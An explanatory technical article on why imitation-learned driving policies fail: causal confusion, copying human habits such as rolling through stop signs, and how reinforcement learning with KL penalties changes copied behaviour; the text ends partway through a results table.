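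Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for a second or more, so when the lamp is on in the recordings, the next action is nearly always to brake. A network can therefore predict most braking from the lamp, with almost no information about pedestrians. But the lamp can't help the network decide when to start braking on the road, because it comes on only after the car has started to brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) used this example and gave the problem its name. In one experiment, the researchers printed the player's previous move as a number on the screen of Atari video games. Networks trained to copy the player from these screens still predicted the recorded moves well, but they played worse than networks trained without the number.

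The policy drove worse when it had more information, which would be odd in ordinary prediction. This happens because the added cue is an effect of the human driver's earlier decisions, but once the policy is driving, the cue results from the policy's own earlier decisions.

A car's own speed can mislead a copied driver in the same way as the lamp, and it is a more common example. In a 2019 study using the CARLA driving simulator, Codevilla and colleagues found that some cloned cars stopped and never set off again, which they called the *inertia problem*. In recorded driving, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later, so its current speed predicts the driver's next action very well.

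Imitation training can favour a policy that just repeats the car's last speed. Suppose a driver waits 60 seconds at a red light and moves off when it turns green. At ten observations a second, that is 600 observations of a stationary car, and the driver stays put in 599 of them. A policy that repeats the last speed is wrong once, so it is 99.8% accurate. A policy that uses the light but misreads it in one image out of 100 is wrong about six times. The imitation loss may therefore be lower for the first policy, even though that policy never leaves the light if it always takes the most likely action. Recording more drives of the same kind doesn't help, because every wait at a red light has this pattern.

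Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image alone, to encourage it to pick up signs of movement in the scene. The same study introduced the NoCrash benchmark, which Guan and colleagues credit with making the failures of cloned cars explicit.

The problem persists in larger networks. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites Diffusion Planner, a recent learned planner that loses nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop driving when it receives extra measurements of the car's own motion. Many planners therefore leave such measurements out.

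### Moving the recorded car

The easiest fix within imitation learning is to create the examples of recovery that the recordings lack. ChauffeurNet, a system that Waymo researchers published in 2018, did this with what Guan and colleagues call synthesized perturbations. These alter a recorded drive by shifting the car off the driver's path and adding a smooth return to it. The policy learns that a car half a metre off centre should steer back, although no human in the recordings did so. ChauffeurNet was also trained with losses that penalised collisions and leaving the road.

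Both additions change what the car is told to do. An engineer chose how far to shift the car and how quickly it should return, and the additional losses explicitly penalize some outcomes, which copying never does.

Perturbation requires the engineer to guess in advance which errors the policy will make. Canevaro and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the steering and acceleration of two planners. Under strong noise, Diffusion Planner's score fell from 82.8 to nearly 40, even though half its training examples had included artificial disturbances. DriveMLP, which was trained in closed loop, started at 86.5 and stayed above 82.

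### Rewarding the car for staying with the human

DriveMLP, from a team at Mercedes-Benz and four German universities, uses reinforcement learning but takes its reward from the recordings. The policy drives in log replay, and at each step the reward compares the car with where the human was at that moment:

r = 0.7 × exp(−d / 3k) + 0.3 × exp(−v / 4)

Here d is the distance in metres between the car and the human's position, k is how far the human moved during the step, and v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The reward for a perfect match is 1. Suppose the human moved 1.5 metres, and the car is 1.5 metres from the human's position and driving 2 metres per second too slowly. The reward is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.61, or about 0.68. Dividing by k means that the same gap reduces the reward less at high speed.

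The formula sets nearly the same goal as behavioural cloning, but the car has to continue from wherever its earlier errors have left it. If it drifts left, it keeps losing reward until it returns, so it learns to return without a demonstration. The other cars must follow their recordings, because if they reacted to the car being trained, the human's path might no longer make sense as a target.

Canevaro and colleagues used the same small network to compare training methods on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. In nuPlan's reactive tests, other cars respond to the tested car by following simple rules.

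| Training method, same network | Reactive score on nuPlan's Val14 scenes |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 32.4 |
| An adversarial method related to GAIL | 58.7 |
| Cloning combined with a safety reward, the approach of Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* | 78.1 |
| DriveMLP's reward | 86.5 |

A gain of 54 points for much the same instruction is striking, and it was about as large for networks from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters. But it somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Planners that rely on cloning with better architectures and artificial disturbances score up to 83.3 on the same scenes, so the method leads the best of them by about three points. On 80 unusual scenes from the harder InterPlan benchmark, DriveMLP scored 37.1 and PLUTO, an older cloned planner, scored 49.3.

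Closed-loop practice also seems to reduce reliance on false cues. DriveMLP drives better when given its own speed, acceleration and steering angle, whereas such inputs made the cloned planners worse. A car that waits forever at a green light falls steadily further behind the human and loses reward, so training discourages it from simply repeating its last speed.

DriveMLP also ends a simulated drive with a penalty if the car hits something, leaves the drivable area or drives at a speed too different from the human's. Removing the collision rule lowers the reactive score from 86.5 to 79.1, and removing the off-road rule lowers it to 78.7. The paper describes these rules as limits on where the comparison with the human remains valid, but they also give the car information that its distance from a recording doesn't provide.

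### A teacher that knows where everything is

DriveMLP receives the positions of other road users and the layout of the lanes as data. Trial and error takes much more computation for a policy that drives from cameras, because the simulator has to produce images. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two simulators. A *teacher* policy first learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images, where it receives exact positions and a map. Then the *student*, a camera-based policy already trained by cloning, drives through realistic reconstructions of recorded drives. In each situation the student reaches, the computer puts the teacher in the same place and lets it drive on for a few seconds. The teacher's path becomes the student's target, as in DAgger, but with a machine instead of a person supplying the labels.

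Da Col and colleagues applied the method to two public models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, and tested them on 441 scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or leaves a four-metre corridor around the human's path. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for completing at least 80% of the route. For comparison, the researchers also tried more cloning on the simulator's scenes and a method that steers the student back to the human's path whenever it strays by more than three metres.

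| System | As released | After more cloning | After steering back to the human path | After OPTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 | 26.5 | 12.8 | 32.9 | 41.8 |
| VaVAM | 3.9 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| Qwen-Drive 1.0 | 25.4 | – | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 55.2 | – | – | – |

The researchers included Qwen-Drive and Alpamayo, two much larger models, for comparison and did not train them with OPTED. Alpamayo still scores well above both students, but it takes nearly a second to produce each plan on a powerful processor. The teacher's plans scored highest, at 64.8 under the same conditions.

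The LTFv6 row is the clearest evidence in this literature that a model can copy human driving more closely and still drive worse. More cloning cut the average distance between its planned path and the human's from 4.34 metres to 0.60 metres, but its driving score fell by half. OPTED left it further from the human path, at 1.67 metres, but with more than three times the score.

Despite the improvement, the share of scenes in which LTFv6 caused a collision rose from 10.2% to 23.4% after OPTED. Da Col and colleagues reply that the car now gets much further before anything ends the scene, and that the distance between collisions is about the same as before. That is fair, but it means the gain came from staying on the road and making progress, with no improvement in avoiding other cars.

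VaVAM isn't given its own speed, which guards against false cues but contributes to errors on fast roads. Because it also learned mostly from slow city driving, it plans paths there that are too slow for the car's actual speed, and the car swerves as the controller tries to follow them. Limiting combined braking and cornering raised its score after OPTED training from 37.1 to 50.6, a larger gain than OPTED had over the next best training method.

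These repairs teach a car to recover from its own errors and make false cues less useful, but they don't check whether the human's path was good. ChauffeurNet's synthetic recoveries lead back to that path, and DriveMLP's reward is highest when the car is exactly on it, even if the recorded driver cut a corner.

OPTED is a partial exception, because its teacher learns from a written reward. The teacher earns points for progress along a route and loses them for collisions and leaving the road, and it may drive in ways that no human demonstrated. But the route is the recorded driver's path, and the teacher gets a small bonus for reaching the place where that driver was a fixed time later. The reward has no term for traffic lights, yet in one scene that the paper illustrates, VaVAM stops correctly at a red light after the training. That behaviour most likely came from the human driver, either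 through the original cloning or through the bonus.

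## Which human faults are copied with the skill?

Drivers break traffic rules for different reasons, and a policy trained on recordings of their driving copies some of their faults far more readily than others. A *lapse* is a mistake the driver would have avoided with more care, such as drifting over the centre line while looking at a phone. A *shared habit* is something most drivers do deliberately even though it is illegal, such as rolling through a stop sign on an empty street. A *justified breach* breaks the letter of a rule for a reason a sensible driving examiner would accept, such as crossing a solid line to pass a van that blocks the lane.

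Nothing in the recordings marks the difference. A lapse, a habit and a justified breach all appear as a series of positions and speeds.

### Why lapses can wash out and habits cannot

Suppose ten drivers each make a mistake in 10% of situations, independently of one another. Six or more of them will make a mistake in the same situation only about once in 6,800 situations. A policy that learns from all ten and takes the most probable action will therefore almost always act correctly, so it can drive better than any of the people it copied.

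This only works if the policy takes the most probable action. If it draws actions at random from the probabilities it has learned, it makes a mistake in 10% of cases, as the drivers do. If it learns an average path, each lapse shifts that path slightly. For example, when nine drivers pass a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare and the tenth leaves 0.5, the average is 1.4. The mistakes also have to be independent. If a hedge hides a stop sign, all ten drivers can miss it, and then the majority is wrong.

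A policy that always takes the most probable action gets rid of drivers' occasional lapses, but it also makes their common habits universal. If 99% of drivers roll through a certain kind of stop sign, rolling is the most probable action, so the policy rolls every time. It therefore complies slightly less often than the drivers, 1% of whom stopped. More recordings of the same driving only make the 99% estimate more precise.

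Justified breaches are harder to classify. Suppose 1,000 recordings show a street with a solid centre line. A van blocks the lane in 20 of them, and 18 of those drivers cross the line to get past. Ten of the other 980 drivers drift across through inattention. Only 28 of the 1,000 drivers cross the line, but crossing is the normal response to a van blocking the lane. A policy that recognises the blocked lane will cross there and almost nowhere else, as it should.

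If an engineer deletes every recording in which the car crosses the line, this removes the ten lapses but also all 18 examples of how to pass the van. The only remaining recordings of drivers behind a van are the two in which they waited, so the car learns to wait too, possibly until the van leaves.

Counting can separate the ten lapses from the 18 justified breaches because lapses are rare even in the situations where they occur. But most drivers commit justified breaches and follow shared habits whenever the situation arises, so counting can't tell these two apart, and someone has to judge which of them the car should copy.

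### Tesla and the stop sign

In the United States, a driver must come to a complete halt at a stop sign even if nobody else is around. Tesla first wrote the habit of ignoring this into its software by hand. In October 2020 it gave early testers of Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that drives under the owner's supervision, a function called "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists the conditions under which the car would roll through:

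- The owner had switched the function on.
- The junction was an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

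If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall the software in 53,822 cars through an update that disabled the function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, although Tesla decided on it the day after the second meeting. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, and Insurance Journal (2022) quoted Elon Musk's response that "there were no safety issues".

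About a year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the system. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included incomplete stops.

Tesla later replaced the hand-written driving code with a network trained on customers' driving. The regulator had been able to read the seven conditions for the 2020 rolling-stop function and have Tesla disable it, but a learned habit has no separate function to disable. During the live-streamed demonstration of version 12 in August 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of people in the data Tesla had analysed stopped at stop signs. A car that simply copied those drivers would almost never stop, so Tesla had to train it specially to satisfy regulators.

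The special training hadn't fully worked by then. Kothari reported that at one junction the car slowed down, drove over the painted stop marking and carried on. At another, it almost ran a red light before Musk intervened. Few people run red lights on purpose, so that was probably the network's own error and not a copied habit. Two incidents on one drive with unreleased software don't show how often either happened. NHTSA has since asked Tesla about reports of other traffic violations, such as driving straight on from turn-only lanes.

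### How many drivers really stop?

Accounts of Tesla's figure for complete stops at stop signs differ. According to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first said that barely 5% of drivers stop completely, and his colleague corrected him, saying that 0.5% come to a complete halt "at all stop signs". This could be the share of approaches that end in a full stop, which would make the habit of not fully stopping nearly universal. It could also be the share of drivers who stop fully at every sign they meet, in which case the habit may be much weaker. A driver with a 40% chance of stopping fully at each sign has only a 0.4% chance of doing so at six in a row.

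Tesla's figure is the company's own claim, made by people who were complaining about the rule. Independent observers have been counting stops for decades. Feest (1968), in *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, chose stop signs in California because the instruction is plain and people don't think much worse of drivers who disobey it. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a roundup on an Arizona cycling-law website, collects his result with later ones by McKelvie, Trinkaus, Lebbon and colleagues, and two local authorities.

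| Count | Setting | Full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Feest, 1968 | No cross-traffic | About 15% |
| McKelvie, 1986 | No other traffic; the car had to stand for two seconds | 24.1% |
| Trinkaus, 1997 | Four residential T-junctions with signs meant to slow traffic | 37%, falling to 1% over 17 years |
| Gwinnett County, Georgia, 1997 | All-way stops | 7.4% |
| Portland, Oregon, 2006–07 | Motorists in general | 22% |
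| Lebbon and colleagues, 2007 | No other traffic | 4.6% |

Only the last of Trinkaus's counts comes close to 0.5%, and he had picked junctions where drivers could see little reason for the sign. A newer count suggests that even more drivers stop. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* used cameras at 37 stop-sign sites, among others, and found that nearly 50% of drivers treated the stop sign as a yield sign. Bicycle Colorado campaigns for automated enforcement, and its partner in the study is a traffic-camera company, so neither had a reason to make drivers look good. But some of the drivers who stopped may have had to wait for traffic, and most of the older studies would not have counted that as a voluntary stop.

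A car that always takes the most probable action stops only if more than half of the recorded drivers did. At 5% or 20% compliance, it rolls through every time. At about 50%, which Colorado's figure suggests, small differences between junctions or between groups of recorded drivers could determine whether it stops.

Drivers also roll selectively. Researchers at Iowa State University studied 276 drivers at 46 all-way stops and found that drivers were 7.6 times more likely to make a full or rolling stop when there was a driver on another approach. The older counts in the roundup show the same pattern, and one of them, covering 66 junctions, found more violations where drivers had a clear view. Tesla's written conditions therefore resembled the human habit, since they required good visibility and no traffic nearby, but they added firm limits. In Feest's count, 58% of drivers rolled through at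 between 2 and 10 miles per hour. A policy that copied these drivers could learn to go through at nearly twice Tesla's old limit, and on faster roads, without anyone approving it.

### Faults in a public dataset

Tesla's recordings are private, but anyone can examine the human driving in NAVSIM. Besides the left turn against the light in Las Vegas, Lian and colleagues show a driver in Singapore driving in the oncoming lane. Such scenes are unusual in the dataset, whose drivers average nearly 95 PDMS.

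To see whether reinforcement learning could improve on the worst of this driving, Lian and colleagues selected the scenes in which the humans scored badly and applied their system, PaIR-Drive. It has an imitation branch, which copies the human path, and a separate reinforcement-learning branch, which looks for something better:

1. The reinforcement-learning branch takes a starting path. In training this is the recorded human's.
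2. It proposes small changes in position and heading that correspond to intentions such as going left, going right, speeding up or slowing down. It extends the path a little at a time, so the alternatives branch out like a tree.
3. A simulator scores the resulting paths, and training makes the paths that beat the average of their group more probable.
4. In use, the imitation branch supplies the starting path, and another network predicts the scores and picks the best path.

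For the test on bad human driving, the starting path was again the recorded human's, which a car on the road would not have.

| Scenes and measure | Human | Human path improved by PaIR-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Human PDMS under 85: overall | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| – progress | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Human EPDMS under 80: overall | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| – traffic lights | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| – lane keeping | 46.2 | 66.5 |
| – extended comfort | 56.6 | 49.3 |

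In the scenes picked by PDMS, the human drivers never caused a collision or left the road, and they kept a safe margin in 99.6% of cases. They were mostly just slow. NAVSIM had already dropped scenes with a human score under 80, so these drivers all scored between 80 and 85. Some may have been dawdling and others may have been waiting for somebody to cross, but PDMS gives both the same low mark for progress. Calling this group "bad" human driving means accepting PDMS's definition of good driving.

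The scenes picked by EPDMS contain more serious faults. A traffic-light score of 70.4 means the benchmark recorded a violation in nearly 30% of them. PaIR-Drive reduced that to 22.5%, so about three quarters of the violations remained even after training that aimed to do better than the human. A scene in which the car now obeys the light goes from 0 to perhaps 70 points, and such scenes probably account for about half of the overall gain of 10.8. Extended comfort got worse. It also fell when DiffusionDrive, a recent learned planner, served as the imitation branch and supplied the starting path. That system raised EPDMS on the ordinary test set by 3.6 points, but extended comfort dropped from 87.6 to 74.0.

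### When the benchmark forgives the human

Lian and colleagues must have scored the human drivers without the human filter in version 2 of NAVSIM, because the drivers' traffic-light score was 70.4. The filter removes the penalty for any fault that the recorded driver also committed, so a driver compared with himself would always get full marks for traffic lights.

Suppose the human runs the light in 10 of 1,000 scenes. Without the filter, a policy that copies all ten violations scores 99% on traffic lights, and one that stops at every red light scores 100%. With the filter, both score 100%, and the policy that stops may even score lower overall if stopping reduces its progress.

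Cao and colleagues designed the filter for justified breaches and labelling errors, but it applies equally to drivers' lapses and shared habits. It therefore removes penalties most often for the faults that drivers commit most often. A developer who uses the filtered score as a reward removes the penalty from training as well as from the test in scenes where the recorded driver committed the fault.

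Without the filter, label errors become a problem. *NAVSIM* reports that human drivers scored 91% before it filtered its scenes and 95% afterwards. It dropped the low-scoring scenes partly to remove bad annotations, such as inaccurate boxes around other vehicles. If a box is half a metre too wide, a driver who passes safely can appear to have hit the vehicle.

When real faults are rare, errors like this can easily outnumber them. Suppose drivers run a red light in one scene out of 1,000, and wrong labels make it look as if they did in another three. Three quarters of the recorded violations are then false, even though the labels are right 99.7% of the time. Lian and colleagues picked their bad scenes by score alone, so an unknown part of their gain may come from "correcting" drivers who did nothing wrong, which would have taught the car to stop at a green light in those scenes.

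Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Lian and colleagues present the Singapore driver in the opposite lane as bad behaviour that could mislead a policy. Cao and colleagues wanted their filter to allow drivers to enter the opposite lane briefly to pass an obstacle. Both can be right about their own case, but a score that checks only which lane the car is in treats both cases the same.

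### Better drivers, or more weight on the good drives

The obvious remedy is to copy better drivers. Tesla Oracle (2023), a Tesla-focused blog, reported Musk as saying that for version 12, when the car made a poor decision, Tesla gave the network more video of good drivers in that kind of situation. The software that selected the video combined ordinary code and AI.

Selecting good drivers reduces lapses, because attentive people have fewer of them, but it does much less to remove common habits. If 99% of all drivers and 97% of the best drivers roll through stop signs, a car that copies only the best drivers would still roll through them. The selection would have to pick out full stops specifically, and someone would first have to decide that full stops are correct.

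Reweighting keeps all the recordings but counts some more than others. If Tesla's 0.5% is the share of approaches that end in a full stop, 100,000 recorded approaches contain 500 stops and 99,500 rolls. Each stop must then count more than 199 times as much as each roll for stopping to become the most probable action. If the policy chooses at random from its learned probabilities, each stop must count about 19,700 times as much as each roll for the car to stop 99% of the time.

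Weights that large also amplify everything else about those 500 approaches. Many of the drivers may have been learners, or had a police car behind them, and the policy may copy a learner's hesitant way of pulling out along with the stop. Worse, most of the full stops may have happened because another car was coming. Giving those stops extra weight would teach the policy to stop for traffic, which it probably did already, and would do little to make it stop at empty junctions. The developer needs recordings of people who stopped when nothing forced them to, and the simplest way to get them is to instruct test drivers to stop. Reinforcement learning can also teach the policy to stop, if the reward for stopping is large enough to overcome the copied habit.

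### Learning from the moments when people take over

Once a supervised system is on the road, its users produce another kind of demonstration by taking the controls when the car does something they dislike. The log records what the car was doing and what the person did instead. This resembles DAgger, because the corrections come from situations the policy itself has reached, except that the person is trying to get home safely rather than label data.

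In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected logs of takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. In the raw logs, 35.8% of the takeovers concerned navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles. After cleaning, 11,162 segments remained.

These demonstrations have faults of their own. Some drivers intervene too late, so a policy that copies them learns to brake late. Others intervene when the car's plan was fine, so copying them discourages a reasonable manoeuvre. Ren and colleagues try to repair the examples before training on them:

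1. They create alternative paths for each moment. Five of these start the human's correction earlier, by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. Another 128 are the deployed model's own 32 plans and three randomly altered versions of each.
2. They train a network to score the paths. In ordinary driving, it learns to prefer the alternative closest to what happened. In the six seconds before a takeover, it learns to score the recorded path lower than the alternatives, on the assumption that something about it was wrong.
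3. They replace the recorded path as the training target only in those six seconds, and only if an alternative scores better by a set margin. This happened for about 34% of the moments in that window.
4. They retrain the planning part of the driving model on the revised targets.

The researchers tested the result in realistic reconstructions of 596 difficult scenes, taken from takeover logs they had kept out of training. A scene counted as a success if the model produced a valid path and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb. The comparison uses the 587 scenes that ran properly for every method.

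| Scenes | Deployed model | Copying the takeovers directly | Revised targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junctions | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |

Copying the takeovers directly helped overall but made the car slightly worse when others cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle. That fits the worry about late and needless interventions, though the differences are small. In the obstacle scenes, the car succeeded in 20, 19 and 25 of 49. The improvement on left turns is more convincing, with 20, 30 and 34 successes out of 47.

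When the researchers revised more targets, replacing the recorded path whenever any alternative scored higher, they changed about 78% of them and the success rate fell by two points. Using only one time shift instead of five lowered it by about six points, which suggests that the right amount of anticipation varies from scene to scene. All of these results come from simulation with log replay, where other road users repeat their recorded movements, so nobody could react badly to the car swerving or braking earlier.

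Takeovers can correct lapses and the policy's own errors, but they are unlikely to correct bad habits that the person supervising the car shares. A person who rolls through stop signs has no reason to intervene when the car does the same. She is more likely to intervene when it sits at an empty junction for three seconds, and under the rule in step 2, that takeover would count against the full stop. Ren and colleagues don't report such a case, and their success measure would not detect one because it has no term for signs or traffic lights.

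### Should the car do what everyone does?

Some human habits may be worth copying. Drivers predict one another based on what people usually do, even when the law requires something else. Someone who expects the car ahead to roll through an empty junction may run into the back of one that stops. At an all-way stop, other drivers may take a long halt as an invitation to go first. There is also some evidence that rolling stops are less harmful than they look. A 2000 study by Stokes and colleagues, included in the roundup of stop-sign research, concluded that crashes at rural two-way stops happen mainly because drivers fail to see or misjudge traffic on the main road, and that disregard for the sign is not the primary cause.

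But a shared habit mainly benefits the people who share it. Pedestrians also predict what cars will do, and one may step out because the law requires the car to stop. Bicycle Colorado argues that people walking and cycling rely on drivers to stop fully and look. It cites 401 crashes in 2024, with three deaths, that the state patrol attributed to drivers at junctions, although that total includes crashes involving red lights and doesn't show how many drivers had rolled through a stop sign.

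Drivers mostly roll through stop signs when nobody else is near, so a car that stops fully in those cases has hardly anyone to confuse. A driver behind could still be confused, but the car can show that it is stopping by braking early and gently.

A human who rolls through a stop sign at five miles per hour has usually looked both ways first. The recordings include her speed but don't show where she looked, so a policy can learn the speed without learning to check the side roads. Tesla's 2020 rolling-stop function at least required the car to check for traffic, pedestrians and adequate visibility before it rolled.

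The case for copying human drivers is stronger for speeding than for rolling stops. A full stop at an empty junction delays the passengers by a few seconds and rarely affects anyone else. But on a motorway where almost everyone drives slightly over the limit, a car that keeps to the limit makes other drivers overtake it repeatedly, each time at some risk.

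## How does reinforcement learning change what was copied?

Developers who use reinforcement learning to change a copied habit, such as rolling through stop signs, seldom train on the reward alone. Reward formulas leave out much of what makes driving acceptable, so most training methods also keep the policy close to the human driving it started from. How the car drives depends on how heavily training weights the reward against staying close to that human driving.

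### Copy first, then score

The usual procedure has two stages. Engineers first fit the policy to demonstrations, as in behavioural cloning. They then improve it by repeating a cycle:

1. The policy drives in simulation. It draws its actions at random from the probabilities it has learned, so it tries different things in similar situations.
2. A formula scores the results.
3. Training raises the probability of choices that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others.
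4. The changed policy drives again.

Training by imitation first saves a great deal of time, because a policy that started by steering at random would hardly ever get across a junction, and nearly all its attempts would score equally badly.

Two algorithms are common for step 3, and they differ in what counts as "better than expected". *Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, trains a second network to predict the total reward from each situation. If a drive earns more than predicted, the actions that led to it become more likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, say 20%, in one update, so a single lucky drive can't change the policy much. But this limit applies to each update separately, so an action that starts with a probability of 0.5% and grows by 20% each time passes 50% after 26 updates.

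*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, does not use the second network. The policy generates several paths for the same scene, and training compares each path's score with the group's average. If four paths score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.15. Each path's *advantage* is its score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so the advantages are +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. Training then makes the first path more likely and the last one much less likely.

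Both algorithms learn only from the actions the policy takes. If a policy rolls through 99.5% of stop signs, there is a 96% chance that it will roll through the same sign in all eight of eight attempts. When those eight rolls earn the same score, their advantages are all zero, and even a huge reward for stopping has no effect on that update.

### How large must the reward be?

Many methods keep a frozen copy of the policy from the end of the first stage. This is the *anchor policy*, and training penalises the new policy for departing from it. The cost is usually a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

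KL(policy‖anchor) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gives action a, p(a) is the probability the anchor gives it, and Σ means the sum over all actions. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

If r(a) is the reward for action a and β is the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(policy‖anchor)

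The best possible policy is the anchor with each probability multiplied by exp(r(a)/β):

π*(a) = p(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of all the numerators, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short:

1. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/p(a)) + β log Z.
2. Substituting this into J and combining the logarithms gives J = β log Z − β KL(policy‖π*).
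3. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative. J is therefore highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy is π*.

When nobody is around, an anchor that rolls through a stop sign 99.5% of the time has odds of 199 to 1 in favor of rolling. The 99.5% is Tesla's figure for human drivers, if that figure refers to single approaches. If a full stop earns Δ more reward than a roll, the odds of stopping after reinforcement learning are exp(Δ/β)/199.

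- For even odds, exp(Δ/β) must be 199, so Δ = β log 199 = 5.29β.
- For 99% full stops, the odds must be 99 to 1, so Δ = β log(199 × 99) = 9.89β.

A car that always takes the most probable action switches from always rolling to always stopping when the gap passes 5.29β. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the switch requires a gap of 0.53, and a 99% probability of stopping requires 0.99, nearly the whole range of the reward. If β is 0.01, the required gaps are only 0.05 and 0.10. β therefore affects whether the car stops at stop signs, even though it looks like a technical setting for keeping training stable.

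The factors by which the reward multiplies the odds, 199 and about 19,700, are also the weights that recorded stops would need in plain cloning. At its optimum, this kind of reinforcement learning produces the same policy as cloning would if each demonstration counted exp(r/β) times.

If stopping and rolling earn the same reward, their odds don't change. A reward that covers only collisions and road edges scores both actions equally at an empty junction, so the finished car still rolls 99.5% of the time. If the reward also includes progress, it favors rolling, because the car that rolls gets further. A reward advantage of just β for rolling raises its share from 99.5% to 99.8%.

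### The same penalty the other way round

The divergence isn't symmetric, and some methods in effect use KL(anchor‖policy), which averages over the anchor's actions:

KL(anchor‖policy) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / π(a))

Behavioural cloning reduces the difference between the car's driving policy and the behaviour of the recorded drivers. Adding a cloning loss to reinforcement learning therefore adds a penalty for driving differently from them.

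Let x be the probability of rolling. Leaving out the parts that don't depend on x, training now maximises

(1 − x)Δ + β(0.995 log x + 0.005 log(1 − x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = β(0.995/x − 0.005/(1 − x))

A gap of 9.89β, which was enough for 99% full stops under the first penalty, gives x = 0.10, so the car still rolls through about one stop sign in ten.

| Share of full stops | Gap needed with KL(policy‖anchor) | Gap needed with KL(anchor‖policy) |
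|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.29β | 1.98β |
| 90% | 7.49β | 9.94β |
| 99% | 9.89β | 99.5β |
| 99.9% | 12.2β | 995β |

With the second penalty, a smaller reward is enough to start reducing rolling stops, but removing the last of them takes a very large one. The first penalty, KL(policy‖anchor), discourages the policy from doing things the anchor rarely does. The second, KL(anchor‖policy), discourages it from giving a low probability to things the anchor often does, and this penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Engineers choose β separately for each method, so the two columns aren't directly comparable row by row. But going from even odds to 99% full stops takes less than twice the reward with the first penalty and about 50 times the reward with the second.

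Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* uses the second form, adding the ordinary cloning objective to the expected reward. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets much the same effect by alternating reinforcement-learning updates with imitation updates on human drives. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses the first form, with its own imitation-trained model as the frozen anchor. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) penalises the squared distance between the policy's output and the anchor's. For two bell curves of the same width, that distance is proportional to the KL divergence in either direction. *SimWAM* belongs with the first form because it measures the distance along paths that the policy itself samples. Lian and colleagues penalise the difference between the policy and its previous version, which slows training but doesn't tie the result to human driving.

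None of these systems solves the equations exactly, and some add extra terms, so the stop-sign numbers are a guide to how the penalties behave but don't predict what a particular car will do.

The two forms also apply in different situations. A cloning loss applies only in situations that the human drivers recorded, so once the car has drifted somewhere unfamiliar, only the reward guides training. *Imitation Is Not Enough* presents this as an advantage, and it is one if the reward covers whatever matters there. A frozen anchor applies in every situation the policy reaches. Where few humans drove, such as half a metre off centre, the anchor's output may be little better than a guess, but training still penalises the policy for departing from it.

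### Waymo's mixture

The Waymo study, from December 2022, claimed to be the first to combine the two kinds of learning using large amounts of real human driving. Its method, BC-SAC, makes one imitation update after every eight reinforcement-learning updates, rather than running the two in separate stages. The reinforcement-learning part is *soft actor-critic*, in which one network learns to predict future reward and the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted reward, with a bonus for varied choices. The policy practised in log replay on the San Francisco recordings.

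The reward has two terms:

- The collision term is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles. Closer than that, it falls by one point per metre, so passing a van with 60 centimetres to spare costs 0.4 points at each step.
- The road-edge term starts to fall when the car comes within a metre of the edge and reaches its minimum of −2 when the car is a metre beyond it.

The reward has no terms for lanes, traffic lights, signs, speed or progress. Anything the policy has learned about those must come from imitating the human drivers.

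These are the results after training on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, as a share of the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL (adversarial imitation) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Soft actor-critic alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
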